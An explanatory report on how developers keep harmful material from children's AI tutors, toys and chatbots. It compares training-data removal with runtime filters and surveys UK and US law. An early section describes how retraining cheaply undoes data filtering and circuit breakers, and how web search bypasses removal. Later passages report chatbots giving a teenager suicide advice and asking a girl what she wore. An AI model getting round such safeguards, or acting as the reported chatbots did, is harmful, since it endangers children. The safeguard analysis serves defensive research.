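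The filtering had two stages. First, a language model compiled a blocklist of roughly 6,000 terms from the papers, and simple software searched every training document for them. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier, which the researchers had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, then selected which of the rest to drop. Because most documents never reached the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

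The researchers could also skip the classifier and drop everything the blocklist caught. They did this for the first 500 billion training tokens of both main filtered models. For the last 50 billion, they used the blocklist alone for one model and added the classifier for the other.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights. A model could score 46% on the exam by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers made a version without the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format that scored each possible answer separately, with no list of choices to compare. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. Their general knowledge showed no noticeable damage.

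The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on the papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles the model's internal signals when the unwanted subject comes up. A small amount of retraining undid it. EleutherAI puts the advantage of filtering at more than tenfold. In other researchers' experiments, unlearning had been about as fragile as circuit breaking.

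Circuit breaking also failed when the researchers retrained the models on Wikipedia text that contained no dangerous material, while the filtered models showed no more dangerous knowledge than before. This result is more relevant to children's products than the others, because a toy maker who trains a model to talk like a dinosaur is less likely to bring back unwanted facts by accident if the developer filtered them out of the original training data.

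### What it costs to undo the removal

Retraining a model for 10,000 steps is not a lot of work for someone who means to undo the safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the one in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing. The estimate assumes that 10,000 steps are enough, although the filtered models in the original test had not quite caught up by the end. In their own experiments, Maiwald and colleagues filtered virus proteins out of the training data for models that read proteins instead of text. Restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80, even in the largest model, with 3 billion weights.

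Both estimates assume that the person already has the right data. EleutherAI expects filtering to hold back people who are short of data, but not those with an unlimited supply. The WMDP exams and papers, which cover other subjects besides biology, cost over $200,000 to produce. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* likewise describes filtering as a way to slow people down or deter them, and notes that retraining has historically taken time and skill. Coding agents probably reduce the need for both.

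The argument from scarce data is much weaker for some material that matters in children's products. Pornography is free and plentiful, so even if a developer filters all of it out of an open-weight model, an adult with a modest budget can train it back in. When researchers removed pictures of children from an image generator's training data, retraining restored nearly all the lost ability. Detailed drug recipes are scarcer, so removal should hold up better for them.

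### Training a model against the unwanted subject

In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi tried to raise the cost of retraining. Instead of just throwing the filtered documents away, they used some of them to train the model in reverse. They chose medicine as the unwanted subject and filtered out the most medical documents, which made up a fifth of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they took one suppression step on the most strongly medical of the removed documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

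ordinary step: θ → θ − η × (gradient of the loss on the kept text)

suppression step: θ → θ + c × η × (gradient of the loss on the medical text)

where θ stands for the weights, η sets the size of a step and c sets the strength of the suppression. The plus sign reverses training on the medical text, as in unlearning, but here this happens throughout pretraining, while the model is still forming its knowledge.

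Glarou and Jaggi then retrained each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model does. These are the results for their largest models, with about a billion weights.

| Method | Retraining tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
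| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

The advantage over document filtering was about threefold at 113 million weights and grew with the size of the model. General ability hardly changed, though the model did somewhat worse in biology, the subject closest to the removed material.

The absolute amounts are still small. Two million tokens is about a million and a half words, perhaps fifteen to twenty novels, and 0.01% of the model's training data. Every method in the comparison failed before the retraining ended. The figures are also far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measure recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, while EleutherAI used exam questions. A model probably learns the phrasing of a subject well before it learns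 the facts.

Suppression might also work on drug recipes and methods of self-harm, since these, like medicine, consist largely of specialised facts. Nobody has tried it on sexual content or cruelty. Training a model against text about abuse could also make it worse at recognising when a child discloses abuse, which is already a worry with plain filtering.

### What web search does to removal

A model can lack a piece of knowledge and still use it when someone supplies it. EleutherAI tested this with 1,000 exam questions that a language model wrote from summaries of papers in the collection. Each model answered the questions twice, once without the summary and once with it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summary, but with it they did nearly as well as the ordinary model.

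A homework tutor that can search the web can find material that was removed from its training data. Even if the developer removed every description of a dangerous drug, the tutor can still read and explain a page about making the drug when a search brings one up.

A nine-year-old with a search tool might never find the page, or might give up after the first paragraph, whereas a tutor is designed to explain the contents in words the child understands. EleutherAI's point that the model adds little, because someone with a search tool could look the information up directly, may be true of an adult.

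A supplier that relies on removal also has to control what reaches the model. It can limit searches to a list of vetted sites, filter each page before the model reads it, or leave search out. A product with open web search needs a filter no matter how carefully the developer cleaned the training data.

Circuit breaking did stop the models from using the summaries. It could suit a tutor that runs on the developer's computers, where no child can retrain it. But it works by disrupting the model whenever the subject comes up, so if a developer applied it to self-harm, a child who asked for help might get a garbled reply. When the researchers combined retraining with the open-book test, the safeguards failed in every model, whether it had one or both.

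### Fine-tuning services and toys

A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service still runs the model, so it can check the examples customers submit, refuse suspicious ones, and keep filtering the model's answers. An offender who gets bad examples past the check may restore what the developer removed, but still has to get the answers through the filter.

A small child can only talk to a toy that runs its own model, so at first the toy is much like a chat product. But if it has no internet connection, its maker can't update the filter when somebody finds a way past it, and that method will keep working for as long as the toy does. The filter also has to share a small chip with the model, which limits how good it can be. If someone reads the weights off the chip and posts them online, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. Removal is therefore more useful to this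 maker than to a company that serves its model over the internet. The maker can avoid these problems by keeping the weights on a server, but then the toy needs a connection and the child's conversations leave the house.

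## What do UK rules require of AI products for children?

Putting a toy's model on a server also makes the toy more likely to fall under UK online safety law, which applies to services that people reach over the internet. None of the main UK rules requires companies to remove anything from a model's weights. Most set an outcome, such as keeping pornography away from children, and let the company choose how to achieve it. But in its guidance for schools in England, the government specifically expects filtering.

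Much of the law on chatbots consists of powers that ministers have not yet used. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Outcome or mechanism? | What would satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Providers of user-to-user services, search services and pornography | Mostly outcomes, plus age assurance | Filtering with age assurance. Removal alone can't deal with web pages or other users' posts |
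| Section 216A of that Act | Nobody yet; later, providers of AI services | Depends on the regulations | Possibly either approach for preventing illegal content, but reporting it requires detection |
| Section 214A of that Act | Nobody yet; later, providers of the internet services that ministers specify | A mechanism: keeping children out of a service or feature | Age assurance, with filtering where only a feature is off limits |
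| Offence covering tools that generate CSAM | Anyone, including companies | An outcome: no such tool | Not having the tool. Adding a filter would not make it lawful |
| Children's code | Online services that handle children's data | Procedures for handling data | Neither approach. Filtering adds to the work |
| Department for Education standards | Suppliers to schools and colleges in England, as guidance | Both | Filtering plus several other features. Removal alone fails |
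| General Product Safety Regulations 2005 | Makers and sellers of consumer products | An outcome: a safe product | Either or both, if the product is safe |

### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to three kinds of service, according to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). User-to-user services let people share messages, pictures or videos with each other. Search services search more than one website or database. The third kind publishes pornographic images, video or audio. Publishers of pornography have had to keep children out since 17 January 2025, and the Act's child-protection duties came fully into force on 25 July 2025, according to PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks*.

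A chatbot falls outside the Act if its users can't use it to talk to each other, it doesn't search several websites or databases for its answers, and it can't generate pornographic content. If the supplier leaves out web search, the homework tutor meets all three conditions, and the Act doesn't cover its answer to the nine-year-old's question about self-harm. Many companion apps also fall outside the Act. The law firm CMS gives the example of Replika, whose users talk to an AI companion but not to other users.

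A small change to an AI tutor can bring it under the Online Safety Act. If pupils can share their chats with classmates, the tutor becomes a user-to-user service, and the Act treats AI-generated material they share like anything else a user posts. If the tutor searches the web, it becomes a search service. Removing material from the model's weights is least useful in these two cases, because the harmful material comes from web pages or other users.

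The Act can cover a picture on one service but not on another. When people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures, Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X but could not investigate xAI, which provides Grok, according to JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*.

Companies covered by the Act must assess the risks of illegal content and of content harmful to children, and take proportionate steps against both. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, which summarises these duties for school suppliers, adds that services must use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children from the most harmful legal content, which is pornography and anything that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for self-harm, suicide or eating disorders. Services must also give children age-appropriate protection from bullying and violent content.

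Apart from age assurance, these requirements specify outcomes, and Ofcom's codes of practice set out steps that companies can take to achieve them. The supplier of a tutor with web search could probably comply by treating every user as a child and relying on filtering alone. The supplier of a general chatbot with web search would also have to find out which users are children.

Removal could change a company's legal position in one respect. An image generator that can produce pornography must keep children away from it, but one that can't may fall outside the Act. That condition is hard to meet, because in the experiments with image generators, even models trained without any detected unsafe pictures still produced some. Ofcom's guidance also doesn't settle whether a generator meets the condition if its weights could produce pornography but a filter reliably blocks it.

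### The power to cover illegal AI content

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, gave ministers a power to close part of this gap. It added section 216A to the Online Safety Act, which lets the secretary of state amend that Act by regulations that Parliament has to approve. The section itself places no duty on any company. The regulations must aim to reduce the risk from illegal AI-generated content or from people using AI services for "priority offences", the listed crimes to which the Online Safety Act's stricter duties apply.

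An AI service is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small part of the service. The regulations could place on these services the illegal content duties that social networks and search engines already have. They could require companies to report AI-generated child abuse material and give Ofcom powers to demand information and issue fines. They could also cover foreign companies with sufficient links to the UK, and exempt some kinds of service.

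If the regulations copy the existing duties, a company could in principle use either approach to prevent illegal content. Removal would not help it comply with a reporting duty, because a company can report only what it has detected.

The power does not cover lawful content that is harmful to children. Ordinary pornography is legal for adults, and a companion app can legally tell a 13-year-old that it misses her. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's safety online, criticised this gap on 18 March, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). She read out a parent's Reddit post saying that the voice assistant Alexa+ had interrupted a little girl's story to ask what she was wearing. Kidron pointed out that the police have no perpetrator to pursue because they do not regard a chatbot as a person. Ofcom also has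 no duty to deal with individual complaints.

The definition of an AI service probably doesn't cover a company that only posts weights for download, because a downloadable file is not an internet service that generates content. Removing material from the weights is most useful for downloadable models, because their users can discard any filter.

Ministers have to report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they lay draft regulations first.

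### The chatbot offences that did not become law

Kidron's amendments would have gone further than a power by making it a crime to supply an unsafe chatbot. The Lords added them to the bill in March against the government's wishes. House of Commons Library (2026) lists them among the changes the Lords had made by 25 March, and the full text is in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, a list of amendments dated 15 April.

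The main amendment would have made it an offence to create or supply a chatbot that produced illegal content. For users under 18, the offence would also have covered content harmful to children, imitation of a human that was likely to mislead a child, and design that harmed a child by keeping them talking. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison. A company would also have committed an offence if its chatbot produced such content and it had not properly assessed or reduced the risks.

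These amendments dealt with both the model and the filter. The risk assessment had to cover "the choice of underlying models, data sets and computational tools", so a supplier would have had to ask the model's developer what data it was trained on. Companies also had to install moderation systems, handle ambiguous messages appropriately, provide fallback responses and let users flag bad content. The chatbot had to refer anyone who asked about suicide to the Samaritans or a similar service, and anyone who asked about experience of child abuse to Childline. A company that relied on removal alone would have had little defence if harmful content had got through, even if its training data was clean.

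One clause needed redrafting. Read literally, it required companies to ensure that a companion chatbot used language suggesting that the relationship should exclude others, but the drafters presumably meant to prohibit such language.

The House of Commons rejected the offences and replaced them with the duty to report on progress. When the bill returned to the Lords on 16 April, Kidron complained that she had met with "process, not action", according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Hanson, the minister, replied that the government shared her aim and disagreed only about the most effective and enforceable way to achieve it. The Lords then voted by 121 to 115 not to insist on the offences, according to UK Parliament's record.

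The offences are therefore not law. Clyde & Co's legal summary, *The Crime and Policing Act 2026 intimate image abuse and AI risks*, misleadingly lists a chatbot offence among the Act's contents. Hanson had a reasonable case for keeping chatbots under one regulator and one set of rules. But that case depends on regulations that the government appears not to have produced nearly eight months after the vote.

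### A crime that applies to the model itself

The Crime and Policing Act created an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to generate images of child sexual abuse. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that the offence is aimed at AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) explains that it applies to companies as well as individuals, and that a similar offence covers "nudification" tools.

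Under this offence, possessing the model can be a crime even if no one has used it to generate a picture. Adding an output filter to the model would not make possession lawful.

The offence is unlikely to affect an ordinary children's product. A story-illustration app may run on a general image model that could produce abuse images by combining pictures of children with adult pornography, but nobody made or adapted the model for that purpose. The law punishes people who fine-tune a model to produce abuse images, but it does not require developers to remove the ability from general models. Making such images is also a crime, so developers need a lawful way to test whether a model can produce them.

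### Keeping children out of services and features

The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* added section 214A to the Online Safety Act, which lets ministers require companies to keep children below a chosen age out of an internet service or particular features of it. Ministers can also limit how long or at what times of day children use a service. This power extends to lawful content, since its purpose is to protect children from any "risk of harm".

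Ministers must use the power in the way they consider appropriate after a public consultation that began in March 2026. In June they announced a ban on social media for under-16s and two measures on chatbots, set out in *Growing up in the online world* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026). Under-18s will not be able to use chatbots that "primarily offer sexualised content". Other chatbots will not be able to offer children features that enable sexually explicit content or sexual role-play.

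Teenagers will still be able to use mainstream chatbots. CMS explains that those services will have to check that a user is over 18 before switching on any sexually explicit feature. CMS also reports criticism that a ban on services with a sexual or romantic purpose would miss general companion apps, where users create their own characters and can become emotionally dependent on them.

A company with a general chatbot could obey the second rule by filtering teenagers' accounts more strictly, if its age assurance works. It could also withdraw sexual role-play from everyone, leaving no adult feature to put behind an age check. Removing pornography from the training data would help with this but would probably not be enough, since a model can still compose an explicit scene from other things it has learned.

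In July, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised further action on chatbots. The first regulations, on social media, would go to Parliament by the end of 2026 and take effect in spring 2027, and further regulations would follow within a year of July. In September, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) repeated the dates for the first regulations and added that the government does not intend to bring dedicated educational platforms under the new rules, so the rules may not cover the homework tutor.

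As of 5 December, there appear to be no reports that ministers have laid any of these regulations. The Act gives them until June 2027 to lay the first set and allows a further extension if they explain the delay. A company that runs a chatbot for children may therefore face no binding rule under section 214A until well into 2027.

Under its newest plan, the government will introduce a bill requiring major technology companies to build protections into phones and tablets, although it may reconsider if they do so voluntarily. It also intends to require apps used by children to stop them seeing or sharing nudity. On 8 September, the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told the House of Commons that Apple and Google had offered to make it harder for children to share nude images. She called their proposals "a step in the right direction" but too small for the scale of the problem (Hansard, *Online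 Safety*, 2026).

A device can do this only by checking pictures as a child takes, receives or opens them, so the plan in effect calls for a filter. Removing material from an AI model would not block a photograph sent by a classmate. For an app that generates pictures, the rule on nudity would set an outcome, and the maker could combine a model trained on filtered data with a check on every picture to meet it.

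### The standards for schools, clause by clause

The most detailed UK rules for a product like the homework tutor are the Department for Education's product safety standards for England, updated on 19 January 2026. They are guidance, so a supplier does not break the law just by ignoring them, but schools can use them to decide what to buy. The supplier that deals with the school is responsible for assuring that the product meets all the standards, including those that only a company further up the supply chain can meet. It therefore needs the developer's assurances about a model it can't change itself.

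The standard on design and testing allows either "safety features integrated into an AI product, or a separate safety layer". The standards on filtering and monitoring, which apply to products that pupils use, allow much less choice.

| What the department expects | Can a model that merely lacks the knowledge do it? | Can a runtime filter do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably prevent pupils from generating or reaching harmful content | Partly, mainly for specialised facts | Yes, apart from missed blocks |
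| Keep this up throughout a conversation | Yes, for what the developer removed | Yes, if it reads the whole conversation |
| Adjust to age, risk and special educational needs | No, unless the company runs several versions of the model | Yes |
| Detect prohibited content in images, other languages, misspellings and abbreviations | No, though a missing fact stays missing however a pupil spells the question | Yes, if its developer trained it for each |
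| Work equally well on any device with a school account | Yes | Yes |
| Judge content in its context | No | Yes, if it has enough of the conversation |
| Update for new kinds of harm | No, someone has to retrain the model | Yes |
| Record messages and answers | No | Yes, with logging software |
| Alert staff to harmful searches and to possible safeguarding disclosures | No | Yes |
| Tell the pupil at once, in suitable language, what it blocked and why | No | Yes |
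| Point the pupil to support | Perhaps, if its other training was good | Yes |
| Report trends in a form that non-expert staff can follow | No | Yes, using the logs |

Removal's main strength is that it lasts through a long conversation, because the weights don't change as a child types. The filters in some AI toys became less reliable the longer testers talked to them. But removal can't do most of the monitoring. If a nine-year-old asks a school's AI tutor about self-harm, the tutor should explain that it has blocked something, point her to help and alert an adult.

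The department also specifies that high-risk alerts go to the school's designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff in charge of child protection, within an agreed time. The supplier has to obtain and confirm that person's contact details before activating the product. Khanmigo's school alerts, by comparison, normally go to a teacher. The department expects reports not to overburden staff, which would be hard with a filter that raises nine false alarms for every real one.

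A filter alone would not meet the remaining standards:

- **Security.** The product has to resist jailbreaking and unauthorised changes, and the supplier has to test each new version or model before release. Removal helps here, since a clever prompt can't recover a fact that the model lacks.
- **Cognitive development.** A tutor should start with hints and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should also track how often pupils get it to do their thinking for them.
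- **Emotional and social development.** The product should avoid "I think" and human-like characters, except in brief role-play with a teaching purpose. It should also avoid remarks that could isolate a pupil from other people, such as "You can trust me", and this rule has no exception. It should have time limits that only a teacher or administrator can reset.
- **Manipulation.** The product should not flatter pupils, make them feel guilty or pretend to be certain.

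The supplier can meet most of these requirements through the system prompt, the design of the product and records of how pupils use it. An output filter can catch some of the forbidden phrases, but removing material from the model's weights can't prevent them, because they consist of ordinary words that the tutor needs for other purposes.

The mental health standard could be a reason not to remove material from a model's weights. A product has to detect signs of distress, including mentions of suicide, phrases such as "no one will help", and a sudden rise in use at night. A model that has learned little about suicide may miss the first two signs. The product must then direct the child to human help, which the department defines as "teachers, family, peers, or crisis services". A supplier should not treat these sources of help as interchangeable, since a relative may be causing the harm.

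The department also expects general safeguards such as a risk assessment, a complaints procedure and tests with realistic users. A supplier could meet all the department's standards without removing any material from the model's weights, if the filter and the rest of the product were good enough.

### What the Children's code adds

A filter that records a child's questions collects personal data, some of it very sensitive. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has issued a Children's code that covers how online services handle such data, but the code does not specify how a company should keep harmful material from a child.

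Section 2 of the code covers the data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks of using personal data. According to the Department for Education, the section recommends testing whether children understand what happens to their data. Under section 11, a service should tell children clearly if it is monitoring them. The homework tutor would therefore have to tell the nine-year-old, before she asks anything, that adults at school may learn what she types. Telling her might discourage her from asking questions, but hiding the monitoring would be worse.

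Removing material from a model's weights creates no new records, so it doesn't add to this work. A company that relied on removal would still have to comply with the code for any personal data its chatbot handled.

The department's standards require a supplier to log what pupils write and update its filter for new harms, but the supplier may not use pupils' writing to improve the product without permission from the copyright owner. For a pupil's own work, a parent or guardian must give that permission. A supplier that wants to train its filter on real messages therefore has to get permission first, or write its own examples, which will sound less like children.

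### Toys and online chatbots

A talking toy is a physical product, so general product law applies to it. The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 require products to be safe in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. A toy maker may meet this requirement with removal, filtering or both. A maker can easily foresee that a three-year-old will ask a toy where the knives are, but it is less certain that a bad answer makes the toy legally unsafe, because product safety law developed mainly around physical injuries such as burns and choking.

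Product law fits an online chatbot less well, because a chatbot is a service that its provider can change every day. The Department for Education still lists the 2005 regulations among those relevant to suppliers of AI products for schools. The toy is largely outside online safety law. A child who talks only to the toy is not using a user-to-user service, and if the toy doesn't search the web or produce pornography, the Online Safety Act does not apply. A toy that works without a connection is not an internet service, so regulations under sections 216A and 214A probably could not cover it either.

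In November 2026, MPs called for a ban on AI toys. A ban would apply even to a toy whose maker had chosen a model with filtered training data and added a good output filter.

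## What do US rules require, and what limits does the Constitution set?

California has already enacted a ban on AI toys like the one British MPs want. It takes effect in January 2027 and applies regardless of what has been removed from the model's weights or how well its outputs are filtered. The rest of US law leaves companies more choice. No federal or state rule requires anyone to remove material from a model's weights. But several states require companies to detect when a user is at risk of self-harm and direct them to help, which takes some kind of runtime filter.

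| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Outcome or mechanism? | What would satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA (federal privacy law) | In force | Procedures for handling data | Neither approach. Filtering adds to the work |
| SB 243 (California) | In force, but its rules for minors end on 1 January 2027 | Both | Filtering. Removal can't refer a user to a crisis line |
| Adam's Law (California) | Signed; most duties start on 1 July 2027 | Both | Filtering plus age assurance, time limits and parental controls |
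| SB 867 (California) | Signed; bans toys with companion chatbots until 2031 | A ban | Neither approach |
| New York's companion law | In force | Mostly mechanisms: detection, referral and disclosure | Filtering, plus the disclosures |
| GUARD Act (federal) | A bill that has passed a Senate committee | Mainly a mechanism: keeping minors out | Age assurance |
| Product liability | Courts decide case by case | An outcome: a reasonably safe design | Possibly either approach |

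### Privacy law and the records a filter keeps

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) applies to online services aimed at children under 13, and to any other service whose operator knows it is collecting personal information from a child that age. Operators must tell parents what they collect and get verifiable parental consent before collecting it. COPPA sets no standard for what a chatbot may tell a child.

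An AI tutor has to collect a child's messages to answer them, whether its supplier removes material from the model's weights or filters its outputs. But a filter gives the supplier a reason to keep those messages. A note on a child's account that she asked about self-harm is personal information about her, so her parents can ask to see it and have it deleted.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces COPPA, tightened its rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A company now needs a written policy on how long it keeps children's data, and it can't keep the data indefinitely. It also needs separate consent from parents before disclosing the data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC has said that disclosing data to train an AI system is not integral.

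Suppose the tutor's supplier buys its filter from another company. If that company only checks the girl's messages, the checking counts as support for the supplier's own operations, and the supplier probably needs no separate consent. If the company also uses her messages to train its classifier, her parents must consent to that use too. The rule makes it harder to get real messages from children, which are the best training material for a filter. For school products, FTC guidance lets a school consent in the parents' place, but only for educational purposes.

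A company, including the maker of a talking toy, may use a recording of a child's voice without consent if it uses the recording only to respond to the child's request and deletes it immediately. This exception doesn't cover a toy that saves flagged recordings for a parent to hear.

Companies that record chats can also be sued under wiretapping law. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* notes that a company can make every disclosure SB 243 requires and still face a class action for recording conversations without proper consent. Removal alone creates none of these extra records, which is its clearest legal advantage.

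### What Washington has done about chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders require information but set no safety standard. A company that relied on removal could describe its pre-release tests but would have little to report about what happened to children afterwards.

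Congress is considering several bills, none of which appears to have become law. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the GUARD Act. As introduced in October 2025, the bill would ban minors from using AI companions and require age verification. It would also make it a crime to design, develop or supply a chatbot while knowing of, or recklessly ignoring, a risk that it will draw minors into sexual conduct or encourage suicide. Developers could therefore be prosecuted as well as suppliers, in which case careful data filtering would be useful evidence that a developer had not been reckless.

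Two newer Senate bills focus on how chatbots treat children. The SAFE KIDS Act, which John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, would create a federal framework for safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and ban chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romance with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

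In August, another Senate committee approved four child-safety proposals, some of them on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the proposals conflict with a package the House has already passed, which several senators have called "toothless". Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, reports that supporters of that act, one of the four proposals, still have to settle their differences with the House.

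A federal law could also override the states. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and the states have continued to regulate AI (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House was negotiating with Congress to block state AI laws in return for federal laws on online safety and age verification. But the administration has asked Congress to spare state laws that protect children from chatbots, MultiState reports. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differences between the states to outlast the November elections, though the elections could also bring a federal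 standard.

A federal law overriding state AI laws could affect removal and filtering differently, depending on its wording. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft that would suspend state laws on AI *development*. A state order to clean training data regulates development directly, while a rule about what a company may show a 12-year-old regulates a product in use. A law like the draft would therefore threaten removal orders first and might not affect filtering rules.

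### California's rules for companion chatbots

Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 243 on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The duties fall on the operator, which is the company that makes the chatbot available, regardless of who trained the model.

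To run a companion chatbot for users of any age, an operator must have a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Removing material from the model's weights could help prevent such content, but the referral depends on recognising what the user has typed. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

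The California Legislature's bill requires operators to report every year from July 2027 on how they detect, remove and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue.

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed a much more detailed law, SB 1119. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him advice on it. OpenAI supported the bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026).

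According to the full text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the new law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement rules don't start until 1 July. For those six months, the two California laws appear to impose no specific duty to keep sexual content from children who use companion chatbots, though the suicide protocol remains in force.

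Adam's Law requires operators to find out each user's age or to give everyone the child protections. For apps, the age will usually come from the phone's operating system, which collects it when someone sets up an account. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that a developer who receives this signal counts as knowing the user's age range. That developer would then have difficulty denying under COPPA that it knew a user was under 13.

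Before releasing a new chatbot that children may use, or substantially changing an existing one, the operator must assess the risks to children, then take and document measures that reasonably reduce them. The law does not specify the measures, so an operator could choose a model trained on filtered data and document that choice as one of its measures. The law also lists 14 kinds of behaviour that the operator must take "reasonable measures" to prevent, and removal is much less useful for preventing these.

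Only two of the 14 concern content that a developer might remove: obscene material and sexual depictions of the child or someone else. Most of the others consist of ordinary language, such as expressing romantic interest in the child, flattering them excessively, claiming to have feelings, discouraging breaks, and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Even the clause on self-harm, drugs and eating disorders is about encouraging them, which a model can do without knowing any method. The law also makes clear that a chatbot may give children suitable information about abuse, neglect and bullying. A model with that knowledge removed would comply but would be less useful to them.

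The crisis protocol must refer children to help. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, unless this would put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. The text lets operators choose between these options, although Lecher reports that they will have to alert parents. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

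Some of the duties concern the product's settings rather than the model's knowledge or outputs. By default, the chatbot must limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, send no push notifications, and not draw on earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The limits may reduce dependence more than removal or filtering would, since they restrict the time a child spends with the chatbot.

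Adam's Law also requires operators to have independent audits, the first by 1 January 2029, or before they first release a chatbot if that is later, and another every two years. The law contains two versions of the audit section, and a separate bill, AB 1405, determines which applies, but both require the audit. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only US companion chatbot law to require both a comprehensive risk assessment and independent audits. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a business group complained about disproportionate costs for startups. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which would include most makers of homework tutors, are exempt from the audits until 2032 but still have to do the risk assessment.

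Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over the crisis protocol, the default settings or the 14 behaviours, but not over a missing risk assessment.

Two stricter proposals failed. An earlier draft of Adam's Law would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of harm to a minor, and let families claim punitive damages (CalMatters, 2026). The year before, Newsom declined to sign AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for minors unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child (Rogers, 2026). Because AB 1064 would have regulated what a chatbot is capable of, it came closer to requiring removal than anything California has enacted, although removal alone could not have met its standard.

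### The toy ban and the homework tutor

The toy ban in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) prohibits making, selling or holding for sale any toy that includes a companion chatbot until 1 January 2031. It defines a toy as a physical product for children under 16 to play with. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* justifies the ban by citing toys that discussed sexual subjects in depth, but the ban also covers companion chatbot toys that don't.

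The ban depends on the definition of a companion chatbot, so a maker might try to avoid it by changing a toy's memory and personality. A toy dinosaur that answers questions about dinosaurs, forgets each conversation and doesn't claim to be the child's friend may not be able to "sustain a relationship". Removing pornography from the toy's model weights would not affect whether the ban applies.

The same definition decides whether Adam's Law covers the homework tutor. Eichen and Leong write that a system can meet it without being designed for companionship, if it can remember past conversations and meet social needs when asked to. A tutor that greets the girl by name and asks how her spelling test went may be covered, while one that stores nothing about the girl between sessions and discusses only fractions probably isn't. The law exempts colleges that provide a chatbot solely for education,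 but not schools.

### Other states

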